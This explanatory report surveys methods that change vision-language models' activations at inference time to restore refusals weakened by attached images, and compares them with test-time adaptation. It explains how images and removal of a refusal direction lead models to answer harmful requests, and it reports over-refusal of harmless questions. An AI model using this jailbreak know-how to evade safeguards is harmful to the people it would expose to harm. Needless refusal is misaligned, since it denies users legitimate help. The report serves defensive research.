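# Inference-time safety corrections and the lessons of test-time adaptation

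## What are inference-time safety corrections and test-time adaptation?

Inference-time safety corrections change an AI model's internal computations during inference so that it refuses harmful requests it would otherwise answer. Inference means running a trained model. The corrections do not change the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Much of the work on them concerns chat models that accept images as well as text.

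Test-time adaptation (TTA) is an older line of work that aims instead to help a trained model cope with data unlike its training data. It does this by adjusting the model during use, based on unlabelled inputs. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, trace its emergence to around 2020 and cover more than 400 papers, many of them on image recognition. Some methods in both lines of work use nearly the same arithmetic, estimating how far an input has shifted the model's activations from where they should be and subtracting that shift.

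### A blank image that undoes a refusal

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model joined to an image encoder, a network that converts pictures into numbers the language model can process alongside words. LLaVA-1.5-7B is a small open VLM built on the language model Vicuna. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave it 1,110 malicious questions that all make sense without a picture. It gave unsafe replies to 1.91% of them when they were sent as text alone, and to 56.87% when a blank image was attached. With the harmless photographs that came with the questions, the rate was 61.53%, so the content of the picture explains little of the increase. Attaching the blank image raised the rate for the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B from 0.68% to 38.51%.

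Not every model behaves like this. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared text-only requests with blank-image requests on ten newer VLMs and found mostly small changes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90.7% with text alone to 85.2% with a blank image, while Qwen3-VL-2B's rose from 85.6% to 95.6%.

*The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports larger swings in both directions. Adding a blank canvas raised the share of harmful requests that pixtral-12b answered from 48% to 81%. On claude-sonnet-4-6 it cut that share from 18% to 0%, but it also raised the share of harmless but risky-sounding questions that the model refused from 12% to 63%. Anyone who carries a correction over from LLaVA to another model therefore has to check first whether images make that model refuse more or less. A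 correction that always increases refusal would probably make the refusal of harmless questions worse.

### Activations and the direction linked to refusal

To see what such a correction changes, one has to look inside the language model. It cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them:

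vector after the layer = vector before the layer + what the layer computed

Researchers call this running total the residual stream and its value at a given layer an activation. They often read the activation at the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole request and is about to start its reply.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed that whether a model refuses a request depends heavily on one direction in its activations. They ran the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, recorded the activations at a given layer and token position, and averaged them separately for each set. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a difference-in-means direction. In a toy model with only two numbers per activation, harmful prompts might average (3, 1) and harmless prompts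 (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so the averages differ only in the first number.

Such a difference reflects anything that separates the two sets, which could include accidental differences in phrasing, so the researchers tested their candidate vectors. They computed one vector for each layer and each of several token positions at the end of the prompt, then used separate sets of 32 prompts to pick the vector that best switched refusal on and off. Removing the chosen direction made chat models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous. Both effects appeared in 13 open models of up to 72 billion parameters.

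*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) still uses the recipe, with 450 prompts of each kind. The calibration set is the set of examples used to compute a direction, a mean or a threshold before deployment. Any quirks in those examples can carry over to the correction.

### Distribution shift, or a camera in snow

Test-time adaptation grew out of the problem of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a car's camera system trained on clear daylight driving makes more mistakes in snow, because the same cars and signs look different. This is an example of covariate shift, the most studied type, in which the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same.

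*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects results in which an unadapted classifier mislabels 25.1% of images on a standard test of small photographs with heavy artificial snow, and a very simple adaptation reduces this to 17.3%. Many image classifiers contain normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from the activations and divide by a measure of their spread, using values stored from clean pictures during training. The adaptation replaces these with values computed from the incoming snowy pictures, which don't need labels.

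Two related approaches address the same problem before test time. Domain generalisation trains on varied data in the hope of covering later conditions, then freezes the model. Domain adaptation uses unlabelled pictures of the new conditions during training, so the engineers need snow pictures in advance. TTA, as Xiao and Snoek define it, trains only on the original data and adapts while the model makes predictions. Many methods update the model's weights, for instance to make its predictions more confident. Others change its activations, and these are the most similar to the safety corrections.

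### The general form of a correction

In both fields, the input moves the model's activations away from the region where it learned to behave well, and the remedy is to move them back. Liu and colleagues plotted the last-token activations of three VLMs and found text-only requests in one region and requests with an image in another, even when the image was blank or had added noise. The language model had received its safety training on text, and they propose that refusal does not carry over well to a region this training never covered.

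Written out, the correction is short:

corrected activation = activation − estimated shift

Subtracting a single vector can correct much of the shift that noise causes in an image classifier's activations. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) compared a classifier's activations on 50,000 clean pictures with those on noisy copies of the same pictures, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite ways. The similarity between clean and noisy versions averaged −0.44. Subtracting the average displacement across all the pictures raised it to 0.51, and a further adjustment for each class of object raised it only to 0.64. The remaining difference varied from picture to picture, so no shared vector can remove it.

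That experiment had clean copies to compare with, which a deployed model doesn't have. When a camera is seeing a scene in snow, for example, there is no matching photograph in clear weather. The true shift is the difference between the model's actual activation and the one it would have had under familiar conditions. Because the second activation is unavailable, a method has to estimate the shift, and its results depend on how it does so.

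For a VLM, the missing reference looks easier to get, because one can drop the image and run the text again. But subtracting the whole difference between the two runs would also remove what the image shows. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues take the activation for the text with a blank image, subtract the activation for the text alone, and treat the result as the shift that comes from having an image. Subtracting this full shift from the activation for the user's input should in principle preserve the content of a real image, and if the user's image is blank, it gives exactly the text-only activation.

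The weak point is the assumption that a blank image is a neutral reference. Zhang and colleagues found that replacing a white image with a black one changed gemini-2.5-flash-lite's refusal rate on harmless questions by 22 percentage points. They could not inspect that model's activations, but the result suggests that the estimated shift may depend on which blank image is used.

Methods also differ in how much of the estimated shift they subtract. Recentering subtracts the whole shift, which is the estimated difference between the activations' current mean and a reference mean. Projection removal subtracts only the part that lies along one chosen direction. For example, if an activation is (5, 4), the estimated shift is (3, 2), and the safety direction runs along the first coordinate, recentering gives (2, 2). Projection removal subtracts only (3, 0) and gives (2, 4), which preserves the second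 coordinate, including whatever the picture contributed to it.

Researchers disagree about which direction to use. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, use the direction from harmful to harmless requests. They found that images, even blank ones, push harmful requests towards the harmless side, and conclude that the model misjudges the request. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, think the model still detects the harm but fails to refuse. Many of the harmful replies they collected contained safety warnings, and the activations behind those replies stayed clearly separate from those of harmless requests. They therefore use the direction from refused harmful requests to answered ones.

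Wei and colleagues object that the misjudgement account rests on prompts whose harmful content had been moved from the text into the image, where it is harder to detect. This is a fair criticism of much of the evidence, but Zou and colleagues kept the harmful content in the text in their blank-image test. The two directions may well overlap. If they do not, a correction along the wrong one would remove something that was not causing the failure.

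### Frozen, per-request and stateful corrections

Corrections also differ in when they make their estimate, and from whose data.

A frozen correction uses estimates made in advance. One version of Liu and colleagues' method computes text-only and blank-image activations for each request in a dataset, extracts the main direction in which the pairs differ, and applies that one vector to every later request. User inputs cannot alter the vector, so it also cannot adapt to an input that shifts activations in a new way.

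A per-request correction computes a new estimate each time. The same researchers offer a version that runs the user's question once with a blank image and once with no image, then uses the difference for that question alone. This fits the individual case better, but it requires extra computation on each request and lets the user's text influence the correction. Some methods combine the two designs. Zou and colleagues measure the shift for each request, using a caption in place of the picture, but remove only the part along a direction they computed beforehand.

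A stateful correction carries its estimate over from earlier requests. The image-classifier method of Murphy and colleagues keeps a running mean of all the activations it has seen and subtracts that mean from each new one. A theoretical argument about how classifiers end up after long training lets them assume that the clean mean is zero, so the running mean can itself serve as the estimated shift. Each new batch of pictures updates it:

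new mean = (1 − w) × old mean + w × mean of the new batch

In the basic version, w is 1 for the first batch, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, which gives every batch equal influence. That suits a camera that stays in the snow. For changing weather, the paper proposes a constant w, so that old batches fade. With w at 0.1, a batch supplies 10% of the mean when it arrives and about 3.5% ten batches later. With either choice of w, each input affects the correction applied to later inputs, which on a shared service may come from other people.

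### Attackers, and two meanings of "adaptive"

The literature uses "adaptive" for both defences and attacks. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) applies it to defences that adjust the input, the model or its activations for each test input, in contrast to static defences, which stay fixed. In that sense, per-request and stateful corrections are adaptive, while a frozen correction is closer to static. An "adaptive attack" is one tuned to a particular defence. To avoid confusion, this report uses "defence-aware attacker" for someone who knows the defence and designs the attack against it.

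The usual score for an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed. For chat models, this generally means the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Papers measure it in different ways. Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the reply contains no stock refusal phrases, while Zhang and colleagues have a language model judge whether the reply is harmful. The choice of method can change the result. For example, if a reply opens with an apology and then gives the harmful instructions anyway, a phrase check would count it as a refusal. ASR figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare directly, even for the same model.

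An ASR also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and internal computations, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs, perhaps for a limited number of queries. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, advises assuming that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works, since its designers cannot count on keeping the algorithm secret. For a safety correction, that knowledge would include the layers it changes and any direction or reference mean it stores. For defences that process inputs in batches, Croce and colleagues also consider attackers who control one image in the batch or all of them.

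## How do recentering and subtraction restore refusals?

CMRM, ShiftDC and JRS-Rem are three published corrections for VLMs. They use different references to measure the shift that an image causes, and they remove different parts of that shift. A small example shows how much those choices matter.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the model refuses a request when the first number is high enough. A harmful request sent as text alone has the activation (2, 0), and the model refuses it. When the user attaches an image, the activation becomes (0.5, 3) and the model answers. The image has shifted the activation by (−1.5, 3), and the refusal fails because the first number dropped. The second number stands for everything else the image contributes, including what it shows. An ideal correction would raise the first number back to 2 and leave the second at 3.

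### CMRM: undoing the shift from a blank image

Liu and colleagues call their method Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM). They assume that the activation has two parts:

activation with image = ideal activation + α × (activation with blank image − activation with text alone)

The ideal activation would include the content of the picture, but not the shift that comes from merely having an image. The number α, between 0 and 1, describes how strong that shift is. Solving for the ideal activation gives the correction:

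corrected activation = activation with image + α × (activation with text alone − activation with blank image)

In the example, suppose a blank image shifts the request from (2, 0) to (1, 1), a change of (−1, 1). With α = 1, the corrected activation is (0.5, 3) + (2, 0) − (1, 1) = (1.5, 2). The first number regains 1 of the 1.5 it lost. The second falls from 3 to 2, which is harmless if the second part of the blank-image shift only indicates that an image is present, but removes useful information if the model also uses that part to describe pictures.

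The paper's final formula defines the vector as text alone minus blank image, as above, but then subtracts it, while the derivation only works if the vector is added. In the example, subtracting it would give (−0.5, 4), which is even further from refusal.

CMRM recovers only part of the loss in the example because the user's image shifts the activations further than a blank one does. This probably happens in real models too, at least when the picture relates to the harmful request. Wei and colleagues covered such pictures with varying amounts of noise. The more of the picture remained visible, the further LLaVA-1.5-7B's activations moved in a direction linked to answering, and the more requests the model answered. They also ranked five pictures for each request by how well each matched its text, and closer matches produced larger shifts and a higher ASR. A blank image has no content, so it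 cannot reveal this part of the shift.

CMRM's per-request version, which the paper calls sample-level, does the calculation above for each input. The frozen version, called dataset-level, uses one stored correction vector per layer. This vector is the direction in which the differences from the calibration set vary most, found by principal component analysis (PCA). The main calibration set combined a fifth of each of two collections of harmful requests with some ordinary questions about photographs.

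A principal component has no natural sign or length, so the programmer has to choose both. Standard PCA also subtracts the average before finding the direction of greatest variation. Suppose the differences for three requests are (1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their average, (1, 0), is the correction the requests have in common. But the differences vary only in the second number, so standard PCA would return (0, 1), which has nothing to do with refusal. Without subtracting the average, it would return (1, 0). Anyone who re-implements the dataset-level version should check whether their PCA subtracts the average.

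A single vector also works only if images shift most requests in a similar direction. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests this by measuring the shift for each request separately and counting a layer as consistent if at least 95% of the shifts have a positive cosine similarity with the average direction. This is a fairly weak requirement, because a shift with a similarity of 0.05 would count toward the 95% even though its component along the average direction is only 5% of its length.

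CMRM changes the last token's activation at every layer. The formula corrects each layer separately, but the residual stream carries each correction into the next layer. Suppose the next layer computes nothing new. It receives the corrected activation (1.5, 2), but the shift measured there in uncorrected runs is still (−1, 1). Subtracting it again gives (2.5, 1), which overshoots the text-only request and removes more of the picture. This happens if the software corrects activations it has already changed rather than the original ones.

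Doubling α in the example has the same effect. Liu and colleagues found that α = 1 generally worked well, while at α = 2 the activations moved far outside their usual region. When they asked LLaVA-1.5-7B how to hurt people with skis, the dataset-level version at α = 1 produced advice on skiing responsibly. At α = 2 the model replied, "I am not sure about something". That reply is harmless, but it doesn't show that the model has regained its ability to refuse.

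### ShiftDC: removing only the part linked to safety

Zou and colleagues try to keep more of the picture. Their method, Activation Shift Disentanglement and Calibration (ShiftDC), is a form of projection removal. It starts with a safety direction, which they compute before deployment:

safety direction = average activation of harmless text requests − average activation of harmful text requests

They used 160 harmless and 160 harmful requests that came with images, and replaced each image with a caption. The harmful ones came from MM-SafetyBench, a test set with 13 categories. The researchers left out five of these, including financial advice and political lobbying, because the models gave unsafe answers to most of those requests even as text, so restoring such a request to its text-only position would not make the model refuse it. For example, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 97% of the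 financial questions as text.

When a user sends an image, the model first writes a caption for it, following the instruction "Based on the request, describe the image". The method then runs the user's text with this caption in place of the image. Subtracting the resulting activation from the one for the real input gives the shift. The method removes only the part of the shift that lies along the safety direction:

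part to remove = (shift · safety direction) / (safety direction · safety direction) × safety direction

corrected activation = activation with image − part to remove

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies matching numbers in two vectors and adds the results. In the example, assume the captioned version also sits at (2, 0), so the shift is again (−1.5, 3). The safety direction points away from refusal, along (−1, 0). The part of the shift along this direction is (−1.5, 0). Subtracting it gives a corrected activation of (0.5, 3) − (−1.5, 0) = (2, 3), which restores the refusal without changing the second number.

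Along the safety direction, the corrected activation always has the same value as the captioned text, so the correction depends on the caption. Suppose someone asks how to make "this product" and attaches a picture of a bomb. If the caption mentions a bomb, the model has a text version it can refuse. But if the caption describes a metal container, the text version looks harmless, and the correction copies that harmless value.

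ShiftDC and CMRM also work best at different layers. Zou and colleagues found that ShiftDC performed worst on LLaVA-1.5-7B when they corrected all 32 layers, and best when they started in the middle layers. They suggest that early layers do not yet represent safety along a clear direction. Liu and colleagues found that CMRM did best on the same model when it changed every layer. The model gave unsafe replies to 4.32% of one set of harmful requests when CMRM changed all 32 layers, and to 16.94% when it changed only layers 5 to 24. CMRM may work even in early layers because it only compares two versions of the same request and does not need a safety direction.

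### JRS-Rem: correcting only large shifts towards answering

Wei and colleagues call their method JRS-Rem, for removal of the jailbreak-related shift. A jailbreak here is a harmful request that the model answers. They use 50 harmful requests with images that the model answered and 50 that it refused:

jailbreak direction = average activation of answered requests − average activation of refused requests, scaled to length 1

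The researchers judged each reply with a list of refusal phrases and two safety models, and kept only examples on which all three agreed. Both groups contain harmful requests, so the direction should reflect whether the model refuses more than whether the request is harmful. But this method becomes harder to use as models become safer. Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 2.4% of the requests in one of their tests. At that rate, it would take about 2,100 requests to collect 50 answered ones.

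For each user input, JRS-Rem subtracts the activation for the same text without an image, and measures how much of this shift lies along the jailbreak direction:

jailbreak-related shift = shift · jailbreak direction

ratio = jailbreak-related shift / length of the whole shift

If the ratio is above 0.2, the method subtracts the jailbreak-related part from the last token's activation:

corrected activation = activation with image − jailbreak-related shift × jailbreak direction

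JRS-Rem changes nothing if the ratio is 0.2 or less. In the example, the jailbreak direction is (−1, 0), so the jailbreak-related shift is 1.5. The whole shift, (−1.5, 3), has length 3.35, so the ratio is 0.45, and JRS-Rem makes the correction and returns (2, 3). This matches ShiftDC's result because in the example both directions lie on the same axis and both references are at (2, 0), neither of which has to be true of a real model.

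The methods also treat harmless requests differently. Suppose a picture attached to an ordinary question shifts its activation by (−0.3, 4). The shift has length 4.01, so the ratio is 0.07 and JRS-Rem leaves the activation unchanged.

| Method | How it estimates the shift | What it removes | Harmful request at (0.5, 3) moves to | Change to the harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMRM | Text with a blank image, minus text alone | All of the estimated shift | (1.5, 2) | (+1, −1) |
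| ShiftDC | User's input, minus text with a caption | The part along the harmful-to-harmless direction | (2, 3) | (+0.3, 0) |
| JRS-Rem | User's input, minus text alone | The part along the refused-to-answered direction, if the ratio exceeds 0.2 | (2, 3) | None |

The CMRM row is based on the assumption that a blank image has the same effect on the harmless request as on the harmful one. CMRM would then add 1 to the harmless request, although the picture took away only 0.3, and so leave it 0.7 closer to refusal than it was as text alone. ShiftDC would return it exactly to its text-only value on that axis.

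The ratio is the cosine similarity between the shift and the jailbreak direction, and a threshold of 0.2 is far above chance. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of LLaVA-1.5-7B's activations, typically have a cosine similarity of less than 0.05. Wei and colleagues found that the ratio tended to exceed 0.3 for answered harmful requests and to stay below 0.1 for harmless ones.

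The ratio is the size of the jailbreak-related part divided by the size of the whole shift, so a large unrelated shift can lower it even when the jailbreak-related part stays the same. An image that shifts the activation by (−1.5, 8) weakens refusal as much as the original image did, but the whole shift is 8.14 long, so the ratio falls to 0.18 and JRS-Rem makes no correction.

JRS-Rem uses no caption, so its reference can also lack the harmful content. If a user writes "demonstrate how to perform this activity" and shows a picture of hacking, the text alone is harmless. The correction would be expected to work less well on such requests. It did on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the ASR after correction was 35.3% when the harm appeared only in the image and 12.4% when the text also stated it. On InternVL-Chat-19B, the figures were 3.6% and 6.1%, so the missing content apparently did not weaken the correction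 there, a result the two-number example does not explain.

### Does the model miss the harm or fail to refuse it?

ShiftDC and JRS-Rem use different directions. Which one to use depends on whether images stop the model from detecting harm, as Zou and colleagues argue, or only from refusing harmful requests, as Wei and colleagues argue.

Zou and colleagues tested their explanation on two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained here to predict from an activation whether a request is harmful. At the middle layers, probes were right about 90% of the time on text requests in which captions replaced the images. Probes trained and tested on requests with the images themselves reached only about 65%.

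They also applied the text-trained probes to requests with images. These probes classified about 95% of harmless requests as safe, but also about 70% of harmful ones. Most errors were therefore harmful requests classified as safe, as one would expect if images make harmful requests look safer. The shift from text to image also aligned more closely with the safety direction for harmful requests that the model answered (cosine similarity above 0.7) than for those it refused (below 0.2).

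*Internal Activation Revision* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger drop for probes trained on text, one for each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens). About 85% of the probes stayed above 80% accuracy on a second set of text requests, but nearly all fell to the level of guessing on requests with images.

That result could occur even if the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. If an image moves every activation by the same amount, the boundary that a probe learned from text will be in the wrong place, even though the two kinds of request are as far apart as before. The 65% that Zou and colleagues report is stronger evidence that the model has lost the distinction, because they trained those probes on requests with images, so the probes could have learned a new boundary if a clear one existed.

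Wei and colleagues found clear boundaries between harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. At layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the direction of greatest variation separated harmless from harmful requests, and the next separated refused harmful requests from answered ones. Linear probes in the middle and deep layers told all three groups apart almost perfectly. They also cite safety warnings in harmful answers as evidence. In one example, the model gives steps for hacking into personal devices and ends with a reminder that hacking is illegal.

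Much of this disagreement comes from the test data. In their probe experiments, Zou and colleagues used implicitly harmful requests, in which the text is harmless on its own and the harm appears only in the image. A typical rewrite turns "How to make a bomb?" into "How to make this product?" with a picture of a bomb. Wei and colleagues mainly used explicitly harmful requests, in which the text itself states the harm and an image is added.

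They raise two objections to the implicit kind. The rewrite changes the text as well as adding an image, so it is unclear which change made the model answer. Harm is also harder to detect in an image, especially when it is abstract, such as fraud or a breach of privacy. A probe may therefore reach only 65% accuracy because the model failed to interpret the picture, rather than because its representation of harm was distorted.

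The explicit data has the opposite weakness, because the harmful words appear in the text and a probe may detect them even if the model makes little use of them when choosing its reply. A probe could also learn differences in style, since the harmless requests came from a general set of instructions about images and the harmful ones came from safety tests. Separating refused from answered requests is even less surprising, since the activation at the last token already helps determine how the reply begins.

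The warnings suggest that the model recognised the harm, but Wei and colleagues detected them with a list of phrases that includes "please note that" and "it is important to note", which are common in ordinary answers. Real warnings often come at the end of a reply, after the model has processed its own harmful text, so they do not prove that it recognised the harm before it started to answer.

Both explanations could be right for different requests. A model may miss harm that appears only in a picture, and also fail to refuse harm that the text states plainly. Both findings can also be true of a single explicit request. In the example, the image moves the harmful request from 2 to 0.5 on the first axis, which could bring it closer to harmless requests. But activations have thousands of dimensions, and the request can remain easy to tell apart from harmless ones on another axis. So a shift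 towards the harmless side doesn't by itself show that the model has lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

### Testing whether the direction matters

Activations can differ along a direction between answered and refused requests without that difference causing the model to answer or refuse. Wei and colleagues tested for a causal effect by changing only the activations, keeping the text, image and model weights the same. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B and explicitly harmful requests from the HADES dataset, each paired with an image containing a related picture and harmful keywords as text.

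Without any correction, the model answered 84.9% of the requests. Removing half of the jailbreak-related shift reduced this to 46.2%, removing 80% reduced it to 20.3%, and removing all of it reduced it to 12.4%. When a component of the same size was removed along a random direction as a control, the model still answered 84.2%. The sizes had to match because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given shift in such a high-dimensional space, so an ordinary projection onto it would have removed very little and made the control meaningless.

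They also tried the reverse, moving the activations of harmful requests that the model had refused along the jailbreak direction by the average amount found in successful jailbreaks. The model then answered 79.9% of them, compared with only 1.6% for a random direction at the same strength. Moving the activations 1.5 times as far raised the figure only to 80.1%, so the model still refused about a fifth of the requests. Something other than this direction must be supporting those refusals.

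The direction does not seem to depend much on the topic of the calibration examples. A direction computed only from requests about harming animals reduced the ASR on requests about violence from 92.0% to 14.7%, while the original direction, computed from a mixture of topics, reduced it to 14.0%. Directions from two other datasets also worked nearly as well on HADES, leaving ASRs of 13.2% and 13.6%.

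These tests are good evidence that the jailbreak direction affects refusal in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They do not show that it works better than the harmful-to-harmless direction, because they compare it with a random direction, which is easy to outperform. Wei and colleagues also ran ShiftDC on the same requests and measured an ASR of 72.9%. But ShiftDC both uses captions and has a different direction, so this comparison can't show which difference made it less effective. A more informative test would run JRS-Rem with each direction in turn, keeping the reference and the amount of change the same.

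### Other ways to change the activations

Several related methods skip the step of estimating a shift. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-GUARD*, start with text-only "how to" questions, 64 harmful and 64 harmless. They pair these up, subtract the harmless activations from the harmful ones, and use a technique related to PCA to find the main directions in the differences. They then remove the activation's entire component along those directions:

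projected activation = activation − its component along the safety directions

This differs from removing a component of the shift. In the example, it would change (0.5, 3) to (0, 3), erasing what was left of the refusal signal. It also resembles the operation Arditi and colleagues used to switch refusal off. Any increase in refusals therefore probably comes from another step in VLM-Guard, a gate that checks whether the activation lies on the harmful side. If it does, VLM-Guard adds a multiple of the activation's component along the safety directions, which pushes the request towards refusal.

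The gate has to check the activation before the projection, which sets the component to zero. It also works only if the request still looks harmful to the model once the image is attached. That assumption fits the view that the model recognises harm but fails to refuse it. If images instead make harmful requests look safe to the model, the gate will miss some of the requests that most need correcting.

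A more elaborate method treats images and text separately. Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery*, first disabled groups of layers to see which ones mattered for safety. The ASR rose most when they disabled layers 16 to 18 of LLaVA-OneVision and layers 12 to 14 of Qwen2.5-VL. Within these layers, the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, mattered more than attention, so their correction changes the feed-forward output.

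They select the image and text tokens that seem most relevant to an attack, then look for directions in which the activations from successful attacks vary much more than those from harmless inputs. They find one set of directions for images and another for text. For each set, they remove the activation's component along those directions and put part of a typical harmless activation in its place:

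corrected activation = activation outside the harmful directions + β × harmless activation along the harmful directions

β controls how much of the harmless activation the method adds. The method then blends the image and text versions, weighting each according to how strongly it changes the activation.

This method subtracts each group's average before comparing how much the activations vary, so it discards the difference between the averages, which ShiftDC and JRS-Rem use as their direction. If an attack moved every activation by the same vector, the variation would stay the same and this method would not find the shift.

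Internal Activation Revision, the method that Li and colleagues developed after their probe experiments, adds a fixed vector instead of removing anything. It can do this for a whole layer or only for selected attention heads within that layer:

corrected activation = original activation + α × safety vector

Here α sets the strength of the change. The best vector comes from safe and unsafe replies to the same harmful requests with images. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it reduced the ASR on one test from 70.0% to 22.5%, while a vector from text-only examples reduced it only to 41.2%. This suggests that a direction from text only partly carries over to images, which may also be a weakness of ShiftDC and VLM-Guard. As with CMRM, the sign needs checking before reuse, because the paper describes the vector as pointing from the safe average to the unsafe one but then adds it.

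A fixed addition applies to every request, whether or not an image has weakened refusal. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces NullSteer, a method meant to limit the effect on harmless requests. NullSteer also steers activations towards refusal, but within the null space of harmless activations, meaning the directions in which those activations have no component. This space has to be estimated from examples, so a harmless picture unlike any of them may have a component in it and be less protected from the steering.

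## How much safety do these corrections restore, and at what cost?

CMRM, ShiftDC and JRS-Rem each greatly reduced harmful answers in the paper that introduced it. Those papers used different requests and judged replies differently, so we can't tell from their figures which method works best. Wei and colleagues, who developed JRS-Rem, ran all three on the same tests. CMRM did far worse there than in its own paper, and ShiftDC did poorly on some requests.

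### Results in the original papers

Liu and colleagues tested CMRM on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 malicious questions paired with harmless photographs. The language model Llama-3.1-8B judged the replies. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the unsafe rate fell from 61.53% to 5.41% with the dataset-level version and to 3.15% with the sample-level version. The rate for text alone was 1.91%, so the sample-level version recovered nearly all of the lost safety. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, fell from 68.03% to 66.14%, and the average reply time rose from 1.13 to 1.42 seconds.

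The second test used 330 prompts that internet users had written to get around refusals, each paired with a photograph. Sample-level CMRM reduced the unsafe rate from 21.52% to 4.55%, well below the 12.73% for the same prompts without a photograph. A correction that only undid the effect of the image should have stopped near 12.73%. Small changes may be enough to stop these prompts from working, since adding a caption to the text also lowered the rate, to 4.85%. CMRM may also have degraded some replies. When asked how to hurt people with skis, the model with sample-level CMRM clearly refused at α = 0.7, but at α = 1 it replied, "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you mean." The judge assessed only whether replies were safe, so it probably counted both as successes.

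Zou and colleagues tested ShiftDC on MM-SafetyBench, using images that combine a picture with harmful keywords. The ASR for LLaVA-1.5-7B, judged by refusal phrases, fell from 70.5% to 43.6%. Almost all of the drop came from the eight clearly harmful categories, such as fraud and physical harm, where the mean ASR fell from about 53% to 10%. In the other five, which the researchers had left out when computing the safety direction, it fell only from 98% to 97%. On FigStep, a set of 520 harmful instructions written out as images, the ASR fell from 62.4% to 8.5%. The model's score on MM-Vet, which asks open-ended questions about pictures, barely changed, from 30.5 to 30.4.

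ECSO, an earlier method, achieves much of that safety gain without changing any activations. It replaces the image with a caption and has the model answer from text. In the same tests, it reduced the ASR to 48.8% on MM-SafetyBench and 9.7% on FigStep, but the MM-Vet score fell to 25.4 because captions leave out visual detail. ShiftDC's main advantage over ECSO is therefore that the model can still use the image.

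### The retest on LLaVA-1.5-7B

Wei and colleagues used explicitly harmful requests from three datasets: HADES (750 requests), MM-SafetyBench (1,680) and RedTeam2K (2,000). The table shows their results with AI-generated pictures related to each request. The last three columns show performance on harmless questions, where higher is better.

| Correction | HADES ASR | MM-SafetyBench ASR | RedTeam2K ASR | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | MME |
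|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 80.6% | 39.3% | 32.1 | 64.0% | 1754.9 |
| CMRM | 73.8% | 49.2% | 46.2% | 15.3 | 45.2% | 679.8 |
| ShiftDC | 67.2% | 44.3% | 33.0% | 30.0 | 64.1% | 1573.0 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.2% | 12.6% | 19.0% | 31.6 | 64.0% | 1754.9 |

JRS-Rem also worked against attacks designed for the uncorrected model. For images optimised to make LLaVA-1.5-7B comply, the ASR fell from 76.1% to 11.3%.

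In the retest, the three models with CMRM scored 679.8, 701.5 and 639.7 on MME, about what a model would score by always answering yes. MME has two questions about each picture, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. In each of its 14 parts, a model can get up to 100 points for the share of questions it answers correctly and up to 100 more for the share of pictures on which it answers both correctly. A model that always answers yes would therefore get 50 points per part, or 700 in total. CMRM, as implemented in the retest, seems to have left the models almost unable to answer questions about pictures.

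### Why do the results differ?

The most direct comparison for CMRM is on ScienceQA, which both groups used with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Liu and colleagues measured a loss of 1.9 percentage points, and Wei and colleagues measured a loss of 18.8. The uncorrected scores differ slightly, so the set-ups were not identical. But ScienceQA's questions are harmless, so the choice of harmful requests and the method of judging harm cannot explain the gap. The two groups probably implemented CMRM differently.

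One possible cause is the sign error in the CMRM paper's final formula. Wei and colleagues also describe CMRM as subtracting its vector, but don't specify the direction in which they computed it. If they followed the printed formula, their version would have pushed activations further from where the model refuses. Another possibility is that their code corrected activations that had already been corrected at earlier layers, which would overshoot. We can't tell from the published results which of these happened, if either did.

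*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* reports results for CMRM-like and ShiftDC-like corrections at individual layers. Accuracy stayed within about four percentage points of the uncorrected model's, and a random direction had a similar effect. The uncorrected models were more accurate with images than without, so the accuracy score probably measures how well they answer questions about pictures. If so, correcting one layer does little damage, and the large losses in the retest may come from changing every layer.

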